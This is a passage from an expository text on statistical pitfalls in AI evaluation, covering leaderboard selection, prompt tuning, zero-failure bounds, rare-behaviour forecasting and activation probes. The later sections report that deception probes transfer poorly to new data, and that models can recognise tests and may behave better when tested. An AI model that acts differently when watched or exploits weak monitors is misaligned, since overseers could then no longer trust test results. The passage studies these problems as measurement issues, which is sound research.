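Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared old and new items for small models trained to solve mathematics problems. They used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems from 2024 and 30 from 2025. The 2025 problems are harder. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also found that most models do substantially worse on them than on other years' problems, so a lower score in 2025 is not evidence of contamination. It is more informative to check whether a training method's gain over its starting model carries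 over to the new problems. These gains, in percentage points, are averages over ten runs:

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |

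The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero disappeared on the 2025 problems, while those of DeepScaleR and OpenThinker carried over almost completely. OpenThinker was trained on worked solutions, and the other four models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the lost gains as overfitting, but can't say how it arose. Problems from 2024 may have been in the training data, or the developers may have kept whichever method scored best on them. The 2025 problems may also have been too hard to show what LIMR and Oat-Zero had learned, although OpenThinker, a model of the same size, solved 26% of them.

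Thirty problems are also a small sample for judging a single method. If a method's gain varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 30 problems would have a standard error of 4.6 points. The ten runs don't reduce that part of the uncertainty.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained a model further on data mixtures with either no Arena data or 70% Arena data, keeping the training budget the same. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% with the 70% mixture. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

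This experiment tested the effect of training on the same kind of data as the test, rather than on the test items. The improvement is real for a claim about Arena users, just as a prognostic model can properly learn from patients at the clinic that will use it. But a reader who takes the higher win rate as a sign of better general ability will overestimate the model.

### Publishing the best of several versions

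Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. Singh and several colleagues acknowledge that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

To measure the effect of chance, they submitted two copies of the same model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins were about 21 points either way, so the intervals overlap. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would typically differ by about 12. If their errors were independent, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high, by the calculation used earlier for the best of ten pipelines.

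Their simulations gave larger gains, but the paper describes them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Part of such a gain would be real rather than optimism, because the simulated versions differed in true quality.

In reality, versions of one model also tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which limits how much luck can separate them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how much this helps. They start from the case in which none of the $k$ hidden versions is truly better than a fixed rival, and ask how often the best of them would still lead by more than $m$. In units of one model's standard error, the probability is

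$$\Pr(\text{lead} > m) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^k\right]$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the versions' scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $G$ is the luck that all versions share, including the rival's bad luck, which helps every version equally. Once $G$ is fixed, the versions' remaining luck is independent, so the chance that all $k$ versions stay below $m$ is the chance that one does, raised to the power $k$. Averaging over $G$ gives the result. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the versions are practically copies of each other, so $k$ has almost no effect.

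At the usual 5% level, a single version needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors of the difference, and the best of 27 independent tries needs 2.89. In the cases that Yang and Chen consider, 27 correlated versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, so the required lead is between 2.32 and 2.78 standard errors. Outsiders know neither the number of versions, $k$, nor the correlation between them, $\rho$. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each possible correlation, the largest number of hidden versions at which a published lead would still be significant.

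The correlation also depends on how it is measured. In one family of models, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all items from two benchmarks, but the versions' overall scores had a correlation of 0.46. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smaller one, with 1,319 items against 14,042, accounted for 91% of the sampling variance, and the versions agreed much less on it. Resampling whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions raises the correlation to 0.92, so the result depends on which population the score is supposed to represent.

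Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that one model on the leaderboard is better than the next one down. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming each developer had tried only one version, so hidden selection was not the main problem for most of the leaderboard. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors.

### The luckiest of several runs

Developers can also choose among repeated runs of a single model. Changing the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a run, can noticeably change a score on 30 problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably the whole range of scores rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers are independent,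 and none of their ten-run AIME results has one above 8.9.

Even the smaller variation is large enough that picking the best run can noticeably inflate a score. R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten runs would average about 36%. That is close to the 36.3% and 37.0% that FastCuRL and DeepScaleR averaged after further training. A developer who compared a new model's best run with the old model's average could report a 7-point improvement even if the new model were no better.

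Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for their three models. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten-run comparison, those models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, and none was significantly better than R1-Distill, the model they started from, which scored 28.7%.

Some older evidence suggests that years of repeated testing do less harm than one might fear. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks in use for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting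 their methods to the old test images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

This reassurance may not extend to AIME, partly because the test is so small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the score of a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score only about 1 point too high. On AIME's 30 problems, each of those models would have a 4% chance of a perfect score, so the best would almost certainly score 100%, 10 points too high.

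### Prompts tuned on the reported items

An AI model's score depends on how the evaluator asks the questions and which tools and settings the model can use. Elicitation means adjusting these so that the model shows the ability being measured. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can still fit these choices to the test. If an evaluator rewrites a prompt until the model solves more items on a 60-item test, some of the improvement will apply only to those items. The same happens when a team tunes a prognostic model by cross-validation and reports the best score.

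The Network calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guide recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

1. The evaluator uses an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items to see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, serves for comparing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, stays unseen until the tuning is finished and provides the reported score.

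With 60 items, that leaves only 12 to 18 for calculating the reported accuracy. If the evaluator keeps 15 and the model's accuracy is 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/15), or 9.2 percentage points, twice the 4.6 points for all 60. A result of 13 out of 15 has a 95% Wilson interval of 62% to 96%.

The tuning set is also small, at 42 items. If two prompts give different results on a fifth of those items, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, and the evaluator would often choose the worse of two prompts that differ by less than that. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A few hundred items may be enough for tuning when a benchmark has several thousand, while a benchmark of 60 may be too small to divide.

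The argument against splitting a small group of patients therefore applies here too. Imagine that an evaluator tries ten prompts, that the model's true accuracy is 85% with each of them, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The typical error below combines bias and chance:

| Design | Items behind the score | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fixed in advance | 60 | 0 | 4.6 points |
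| Best of ten prompts on all items | 60 | +5.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Prompt chosen on other items, then tested | 15 | 0 | 9.2 points |

The inflated score is usually closer to the true score than the unbiased score from 15 items is. This matches what Austin and Steyerberg found when they compared apparent performance with split samples.

That is a poor reason to report the inflated score. Its errors are nearly all upward, and their size depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried, which readers seldom know. A developer who tried 100 prompts would also have an unfair advantage over one who tried three. For a small benchmark, it is better to fix the prompt in advance or tune it on a similar benchmark, so that all 60 items can be used for the reported score.

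### Cross-validating the choice of prompt

Prognostic modellers avoid the same dilemma with nested cross-validation. The Network's guide recommends the three-way split and doesn't discuss cross-validation, so what follows is an inference from the medical methods. An evaluator with a fixed list of ten prompts could do this:

1. Run all ten prompts on all 60 items and record the 600 answers.
2. Divide the items into five folds of 12 and set the first fold aside.
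3. Find the prompt with the most correct answers on the other 48 items, and count that prompt's correct answers on the 12.
4. Do the same for the other four folds and add up the five counts.
5. Choose the final prompt using all 60 items.

This would take much less computation than nested cross-validation of a prognostic model, because a prognostic model has to be refitted for every fold. An AI model's answer to one item doesn't depend on which other items are in the tuning set, so the evaluator needs only the 600 recorded answers.

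In the example with ten equally good prompts, the score would have no bias and a typical error of roughly 5 to 6 points. That is much better than the 9.2 points from a split, though worse than the 4.6 points for a prompt fixed in advance. The error is larger than for a fixed prompt because the results in each fold influence which prompt the evaluator uses in the others. This dependence between folds again makes it difficult to estimate the variance from a single cross-validation. The score would also measure the procedure for choosing a prompt rather than the prompt finally chosen.

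Cross-validation fails when a person improves the prompt by reading the model's mistakes, because they can't forget the errors from one fold before working on the next. It would need a different person for each fold, or software that rewrites prompts automatically and starts again from the original prompt for each fold. Much elicitation is done by hand, and testing on separate items is still the only clean solution for that work.

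### When elicitation is too weak

A score can also be too low because the evaluator did too little tuning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models lost accuracy when a limit on output length cut off their reasoning, and that models trained to follow instructions did worse when the prompt wasn't in the format they were trained on. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved some scores by up to 15 points. The Network adds that a model may refuse a task or misunderstand it under one prompt but not under another.

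An AI model that solves 85% of test items with one prompt might solve more with another, so the score doesn't establish the most it can solve. Using separate test items protects against an inflated score for the chosen prompt, but it doesn't show whether a better prompt exists. A published prognostic model has no real equivalent of this problem, because its weights determine every prediction and rewording a question can't make it more accurate.

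Which error matters more depends on how people will use the result. A customer choosing between products should worry about inflated scores. Someone assessing whether a model could help an attacker should worry more about weak elicitation, because an attacker may try harder than the evaluator did. In that case the evaluator should look for the best prompt, then test the model with that prompt on items not used in the search.

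### Predicting a full benchmark from 50 items

Some evaluators do fit a statistical model to a small amount of data. Because running a large benchmark is expensive, they run a new AI model on a few dozen items and predict its score on the whole benchmark. They fit the statistical model to results from earlier AI models that have answered every item. The limits on prognostic models then apply in full, with the earlier AI models corresponding to patients, the selected items to predictors and the full score to the outcome.

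Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods of predicting an AI model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. They fitted each method on three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. The simplest method takes the average score on 50 random items. A better one fits a ridge regression that predicts the full score from the answers to 50 random items.

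In the smallest case, the regression estimates 50 weights from 63 earlier models. For ordinary least squares, the formulas given earlier imply an apparent error of about 0.2σ² and an error on fresh outcomes of about 1.8σ². Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by shrinking the weights. It reduced the average prediction error by 37% compared with the simple average. Searching 10,000 random sets of items for the best one raised the reduction only to 42%, so careful selection of items added little.

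Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on models they hadn't used for fitting, so optimism doesn't make the errors look smaller, but those models came from the same pool as the ones they had used. When the researchers fitted the methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the simple average. This is like a prognostic model failing at another hospital, and it affects the new, stronger models that developers most want to evaluate.

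One method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from other fields did better than the simple average on stronger models too, although the gains were modest. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the earlier models' results, and uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. With $n$ of $N$ items tested, the estimate is

$$\text{observed average} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\text{predicted average, untested items} - \text{predicted average, tested items}\right)$$

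For example, suppose a model solves 60% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. The method predicts 62% on those 50 and 57% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was easier than the rest of the benchmark. The estimate for the full benchmark is 60 + 0.95 × (57 − 62), or about 55%. If all the predictions are too low by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction, so the method depends less on the new model resembling the old ones.

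In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) improved on ridge regression by letting pairs of items count together and by choosing informative items that don't duplicate each other. Their method performed best with 30 or 50 earlier models and poorly with very few. The earlier and new models came from the same leaderboards, so the better results don't remove the concern about stronger models.

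*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discards items on which past models hardly differed, then uses those models' answers to select a fixed subset of the rest. Discarding such items makes sense for ranking similar models, but a new model could fail an item that every past model handled safely, and the shortened safety test would no longer contain it.

The choice of items also matters more as the subset gets smaller. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) compared five subsets at each size, for three models, two datasets and three measures. In all 18 comparisons, results varied more between the smallest subsets than between subsets with half the items. The average over the five small subsets could still be close to the full result, but an evaluator who wants to save money will run only one.

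### Forecasts from a few past models

Another way to reduce testing is to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from the remaining data. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the score. That limit is generous, because 15% of a score of 60% is 9 points, about the standard error of a test with 30 items. Hiding scores at random also tests only how well the method fills gaps among existing models, which is easier than forecasting a future model's scores.

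Forecasts of future capability often extend a straight line through the results of past models. If $s$ is the typical distance of the models from the line, $x$ is a model's release date and $x_0$ is the date of the forecast, the standard error for one new model is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

The last term grows with the square of the distance from the average past date, so forecasts become less certain the further they reach. Take a measure such as the time horizon, plotted so that each doubling is one step, and let models typically lie half a doubling from the line. These are the 95% intervals for a model released a year after the last one in the data:

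| Past models, spread evenly over 15 months | Interval in doublings | Interval as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±2.6 | 6 times higher or lower |
| 24 | ±1.4 | 2.6 times higher or lower |

Even these intervals assume that progress continues on the same trend and that the models' deviations from it are independent. Models from one developer often share methods and training data, so six of them may provide less information than six unrelated ones. The trend can also change, as AISI's estimates for cyber tasks did within a few months.

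How well the line fits past models does not show how accurately it will forecast new ones. With six models and two fitted values, a slope and an intercept, the average squared distance from the line is only two thirds of the true variance σ². Leaving out one model at a time corrects some of this optimism, but most of the omitted models have older and newer neighbours that constrain the line. A fairer test is to fit the line only to the earlier models and check how well it predicts the later ones, as researchers do when they validate a prognostic model on patients from a later period. With six models, that leaves perhaps four to fit the line and two to test it.

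## Safety evaluations that look for rare failures

Suppose the developer now gives the AI model 60 prompts to see whether it ever provides dangerous instructions, and it refuses every time. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would still refuse all 60 prompts 94% of the time. By contrast, a capability test with 51 successes and nine failures gives the evaluator examples of both outcomes to learn from.

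Evaluators also often write safety prompts to provoke a failure, so the failure rate on the test isn't the rate in ordinary use. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model may get people hurt, which is much worse than the delay and extra testing that follow from wrongly suspecting a safe one. The highest failure rate that the results still allow therefore matters more than the estimated rate, which here is zero.

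### The bound for zero failures

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still allowed, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

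| Trials, all without a failure | Highest rate allowed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure raises the bound considerably. One failure in 60 trials allows a rate of up to 7.7%.

The approximation is called the rule of three in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in medicine to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to the grader of an AI model's answers. If the grader notices only half the failures, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate after zero recorded failures in 300 trials rises from 1% to 2%.

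Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested six AI models on 100 prompts that pressed them to reveal their reasoning. GPT-5 answered but withheld its reasoning on 99 of them, and the other five models never did so. For each of those five, the paper gives a Wilson interval that reaches 4%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%, mainly because it puts the whole 5% error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it evenly between two. Combining the five models into 0 of 500 would lower the bound to 0.6%, but only for their average rate, and only if different models' answers to the same prompt were independent.

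### Prompts written to provoke a failure

The bound assumes independent trials drawn from real use. Ten runs on each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials, for the same reason that repeated runs don't replace benchmark items. Prompts written to provoke a failure break the second assumption. Let $q$ be the share of real uses that resemble the test prompts, $h$ the failure rate on those uses and $g$ the failure rate on all others. Then

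$$\text{failure rate in use} = qh + (1-q)g$$

If the model withstands all 300 hostile prompts, $h$ is at most about 1%. If one use in 1,000 is hostile in the same way, such uses account for at most about ten failures per million uses. That limit is far lower than the 10,000 in the table, but the test did not measure $g$.

Ordinary prompts are plausibly safer than hostile ones when the failure is giving dangerous instructions, which few people receive without asking. This is less plausible for failures that develop in long or unusual conversations that nobody thought to test. If $g$ could also be as high as 1%, the bound returns to 10,000 failures in a million. Attackers who adapt to the model may also succeed more often than the test prompts did, in which case the limit on $h$ no longer holds.

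The failure rate on hostile prompts can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Six failures in 300 such prompts is 2%, but if only one use in 1,000 involves a hostile prompt, those prompts would cause about 20 failures per million uses, plus any failures on other prompts. Even one failure still shows that the model can fail in this way, a possibility that no number of trials without failures can rule out.

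### Events as the effective sample size

When a test does find failures, the relative precision of the estimated rate depends mostly on how many it finds. Six failures in 200 trials give a 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. Six in 20,000 give 0.014% to 0.065%. The second test is 100 times larger and its estimated failure rate is 100 times lower, but in both cases the upper limit is more than four times the lower one.

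Prognostic models for rare outcomes have the same problem. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) includes a simulated study of 200 patients in which 3% have the event. That is about six events, or 0.75 for each weight in the model.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the sample sizes needed to predict bloodstream infections from catheters, using a logistic regression with 21 weights and an expected C-statistic of 0.75. The model needed 7,027 catheter episodes if 3.14% led to infection and 16,621 if 1.31% did. Either sample would contain about 220 infections.

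In the pre-eclampsia and blood-clot example, the number of events differed between the two studies because those calculations held R² fixed. For a given C-statistic, R² falls roughly in proportion to the event rate, so a rarer event requires more patients but about the same number of events. A developer who wants to predict which conversations go wrong, and has a million logged conversations with 12 known failures, is therefore not much better off than the invented team with 12 deaths.

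### Forecasting failures rarer than any observed

Evaluators can estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure even when they have seen none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour each time the model answers it. A prompt that the model refused once might still produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. Even if 100,000 prompts each have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

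Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts:

1. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability $p$ for each of, say, 1,000 prompts. For one exact answer, the model's own word probabilities provide it directly. For a broader behaviour, the evaluator has to sample many answers to each prompt.
2. The evaluator converts each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
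3. Using only the ten highest scores, the evaluator fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. It implies that the worst of $n$ prompts has a probability $p_n$ that follows

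$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where the fitted line determines $C$ and $\beta$. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts thus multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p_n$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.9 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.6% and 2%.

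Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 hazardous substances. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared the forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

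Underestimates are the more serious errors here because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

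The forecast holds only if the prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they won't if attackers adapt. The line must also be straight within the range tested and stay straight beyond it. Jones and colleagues checked this for up to about three orders of magnitude, but real use can involve billions of prompts. The line is fitted to ten prompts, so a different test set could give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues list adding uncertainty estimates as future work.

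*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similarly reliable forecasts, using 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the risk in the other 70%. This mainly tests forecasting for unseen prompts, not for much larger sets, since the second set is only 2.3 times as large as the first. The prompts consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If paraphrases of the same request fell into both sets, the "unseen" prompts were not entirely new.

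### A trial that found no significant difference

The zero-failure bound is of little use when the event also happens without the product under test. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that no liver events in 1,250 patients would put the upper bound on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such events were expected regardless of the drug, so the study added comparison groups. Likewise, to find out whether AI models help novices with risky laboratory work, researchers need a group of novices who work without them.

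Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The p-value was 0.76.

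It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that the models gave no help. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut completion by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm shows why the interval is so wide:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{77} + \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{76}} = 0.65$$

Nearly all of it comes from the four and the five. With the same nine completions among thousands of participants, it would be 0.67.

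Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed without AI models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. An 80% chance would have required roughly 315 people per group.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62; the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). The interval includes 1 (no effect), but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 86%. Participants with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people contribute to every step and only those who complete one can reach the next.

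To show that a model is safe, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large an effect would be unacceptable, then show that the interval excludes it. The combined estimate would rule out a threefold increase but not a 1.5-fold one. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is fair if "substantially" means more than about 2.6 times. They also caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

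### Classifiers that flag unwanted behaviour

Some developers try to catch failures with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Researchers often fit the probe by logistic regression to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. This is how a prognostic model is built, with activations as the predictors and unwanted behaviour as the event. A probe may have thousands of predictors and only a handful of events, and its developers often report cross-validated accuracy.

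Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty. Adding many negative examples raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared. They could measure this because they had plenty of other positive examples for testing, which a developer with only three real cases would lack. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 for an AUC of 0.90 measured on three positive and 1,750 negative examples, and more negative examples would hardly reduce that error.

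Leakage between folds also affects probes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes had cross-validated AUCs close to 1 even on control data that contained nothing to learn. Short or formulaic answers produced identical activations, and copies ended up in both training and test folds. The researchers fixed this by keeping duplicates in the same fold, as one would with several records from one patient.

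Even without such duplicates, cross-validation tests a probe only on data built in the same way as its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for probes that flag malicious prompts, a related task with far more data (105,000 examples from 18 datasets). For one AI model, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, while holding out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912. Across four AI models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

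Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. That can't fully explain the gap, because a large one remained among datasets that contained both kinds. More prompts from the same 18 sources would not solve the problem.

The drop can be larger for probes that flag a model's own behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), one deception probe had an AUC of 0.948 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.98) on test examples from its own dataset, but 0.669 (0.63 to 0.71) on role-playing data. The first interval does not account for a change in the type of example. The same probe scored 0.959 on a different unfamiliar dataset, so a probe that transfers well to one new dataset may not transfer well to another.

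An AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a probe would raise. If one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. The deception probe's test data had fewer than 100 honest examples, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. On the role-playing data, at the threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the probe caught 1.1% of the deceptive ones, about what random flagging would catch.

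*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how two probes can score equally well in cross-validation but behave in opposite ways on other data. If the model is instructed to give the true answer in every training example, a probe that detects truth and one that detects the instructed answer fit the data equally well, and no division into folds can distinguish them. When the model is instructed to give a false answer, the two probes give opposite results. In one comparison, two probes with perfect scores on held-out examples had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 when tested on the same set of trials with a different design.

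Researchers can also test a probe by experiment, which a prognostic model rarely allows. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict how the AI model Llama would respond, with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87. Adding the probe's pattern to Llama's activations raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%. Removing it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. These results are better evidence than the 0.87 alone that the probe found something relevant to the behaviour.

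Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also labelled 94.5% of ordinary prompts rewritten in a benchmark's format as tests. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, the share of rewritten ordinary prompts mislabelled as tests fell to 7.2%.

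Models may still be able to recognize tests even though these probes are weak. Devbunova cites work by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from real-use transcripts with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will understate how often it fails in real use. Adding test items would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove that bias.

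## Reporting standards for prognostic models and for AI evaluations

Readers can spot the faults of a small study only if its authors describe what they did. Nobody can tell from the 85% figure alone whether the invented team cross-validated its model, tuned it on the same patients or tried nine other models first. A reporting standard lists what authors must disclose, but doesn't require the study to be sound or the model to be accurate. A team could fit a useless model to 20 patients, report a C-statistic of 0.52 and still satisfy every item on the list.

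### From TRIPOD to TRIPOD+AI

The main standard for prognostic and diagnostic models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). The first version, from 2015, had 37 items: 25 for every study, six for studies that develop a model, and six for studies that test an existing one. Its developers mainly had regression in mind. A regression model can be written as one equation, but many machine-learning models can't, and papers sometimes leave it unclear which predictors the model uses.

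*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist with one that covers both regression and machine learning, in 27 main items divided into 52 parts. Collins and colleagues began with 65 candidate items and surveyed specialists in two rounds; 170 people completed the first and 200 the second. An item normally needed at least 70% of respondents to call it desirable or essential, and a meeting of 28 people discussed the doubtful ones. The checklist therefore rests on expert agreement about what readers need, not on experiments showing which disclosures lead to better models.

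The new version also uses "evaluation" instead of "validation", because "validation" means different things in medicine and machine learning. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Stone had objected to the term "validation" 50 years earlier.

### The items that matter most in a small study

Item 10 requires authors to explain how they arrived at the number of patients and to "justify that the study size was sufficient to answer the research question", separately for developing and evaluating the model. The 2015 version required only the explanation. Authors must also give details of "any" sample size calculation, so a team that made none can still comply by justifying its numbers another way.

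Item 12a requires authors to describe how they used the data, including "whether the data were partitioned, considering any sample size requirements". A team that set aside ten of its 54 patients for testing would have to report this, and readers could then see that the test set was too small to give a reliable estimate of accuracy.

Item 12c requires papers to report the type of model, the reasons for choosing it and "all model building steps, including any hyperparameter tuning, and method for internal validation". (Hyperparameters are settings such as the strength of shrinkage.) Item 9a requires them to report any selection of predictors before the modelling began. These details should reveal most of the leakage described earlier, but the main checklist doesn't explicitly require authors to say which steps they repeated inside each fold. A paper could therefore meet both items and still,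 like the pancreatitis study, not give readers enough detail to tell whether its accuracy is inflated.

Item 12d requires authors to say whether and how they measured variation in the model's weights and performance between hospitals, countries or other groups of patients. If they did, item 23b requires them to report the results.

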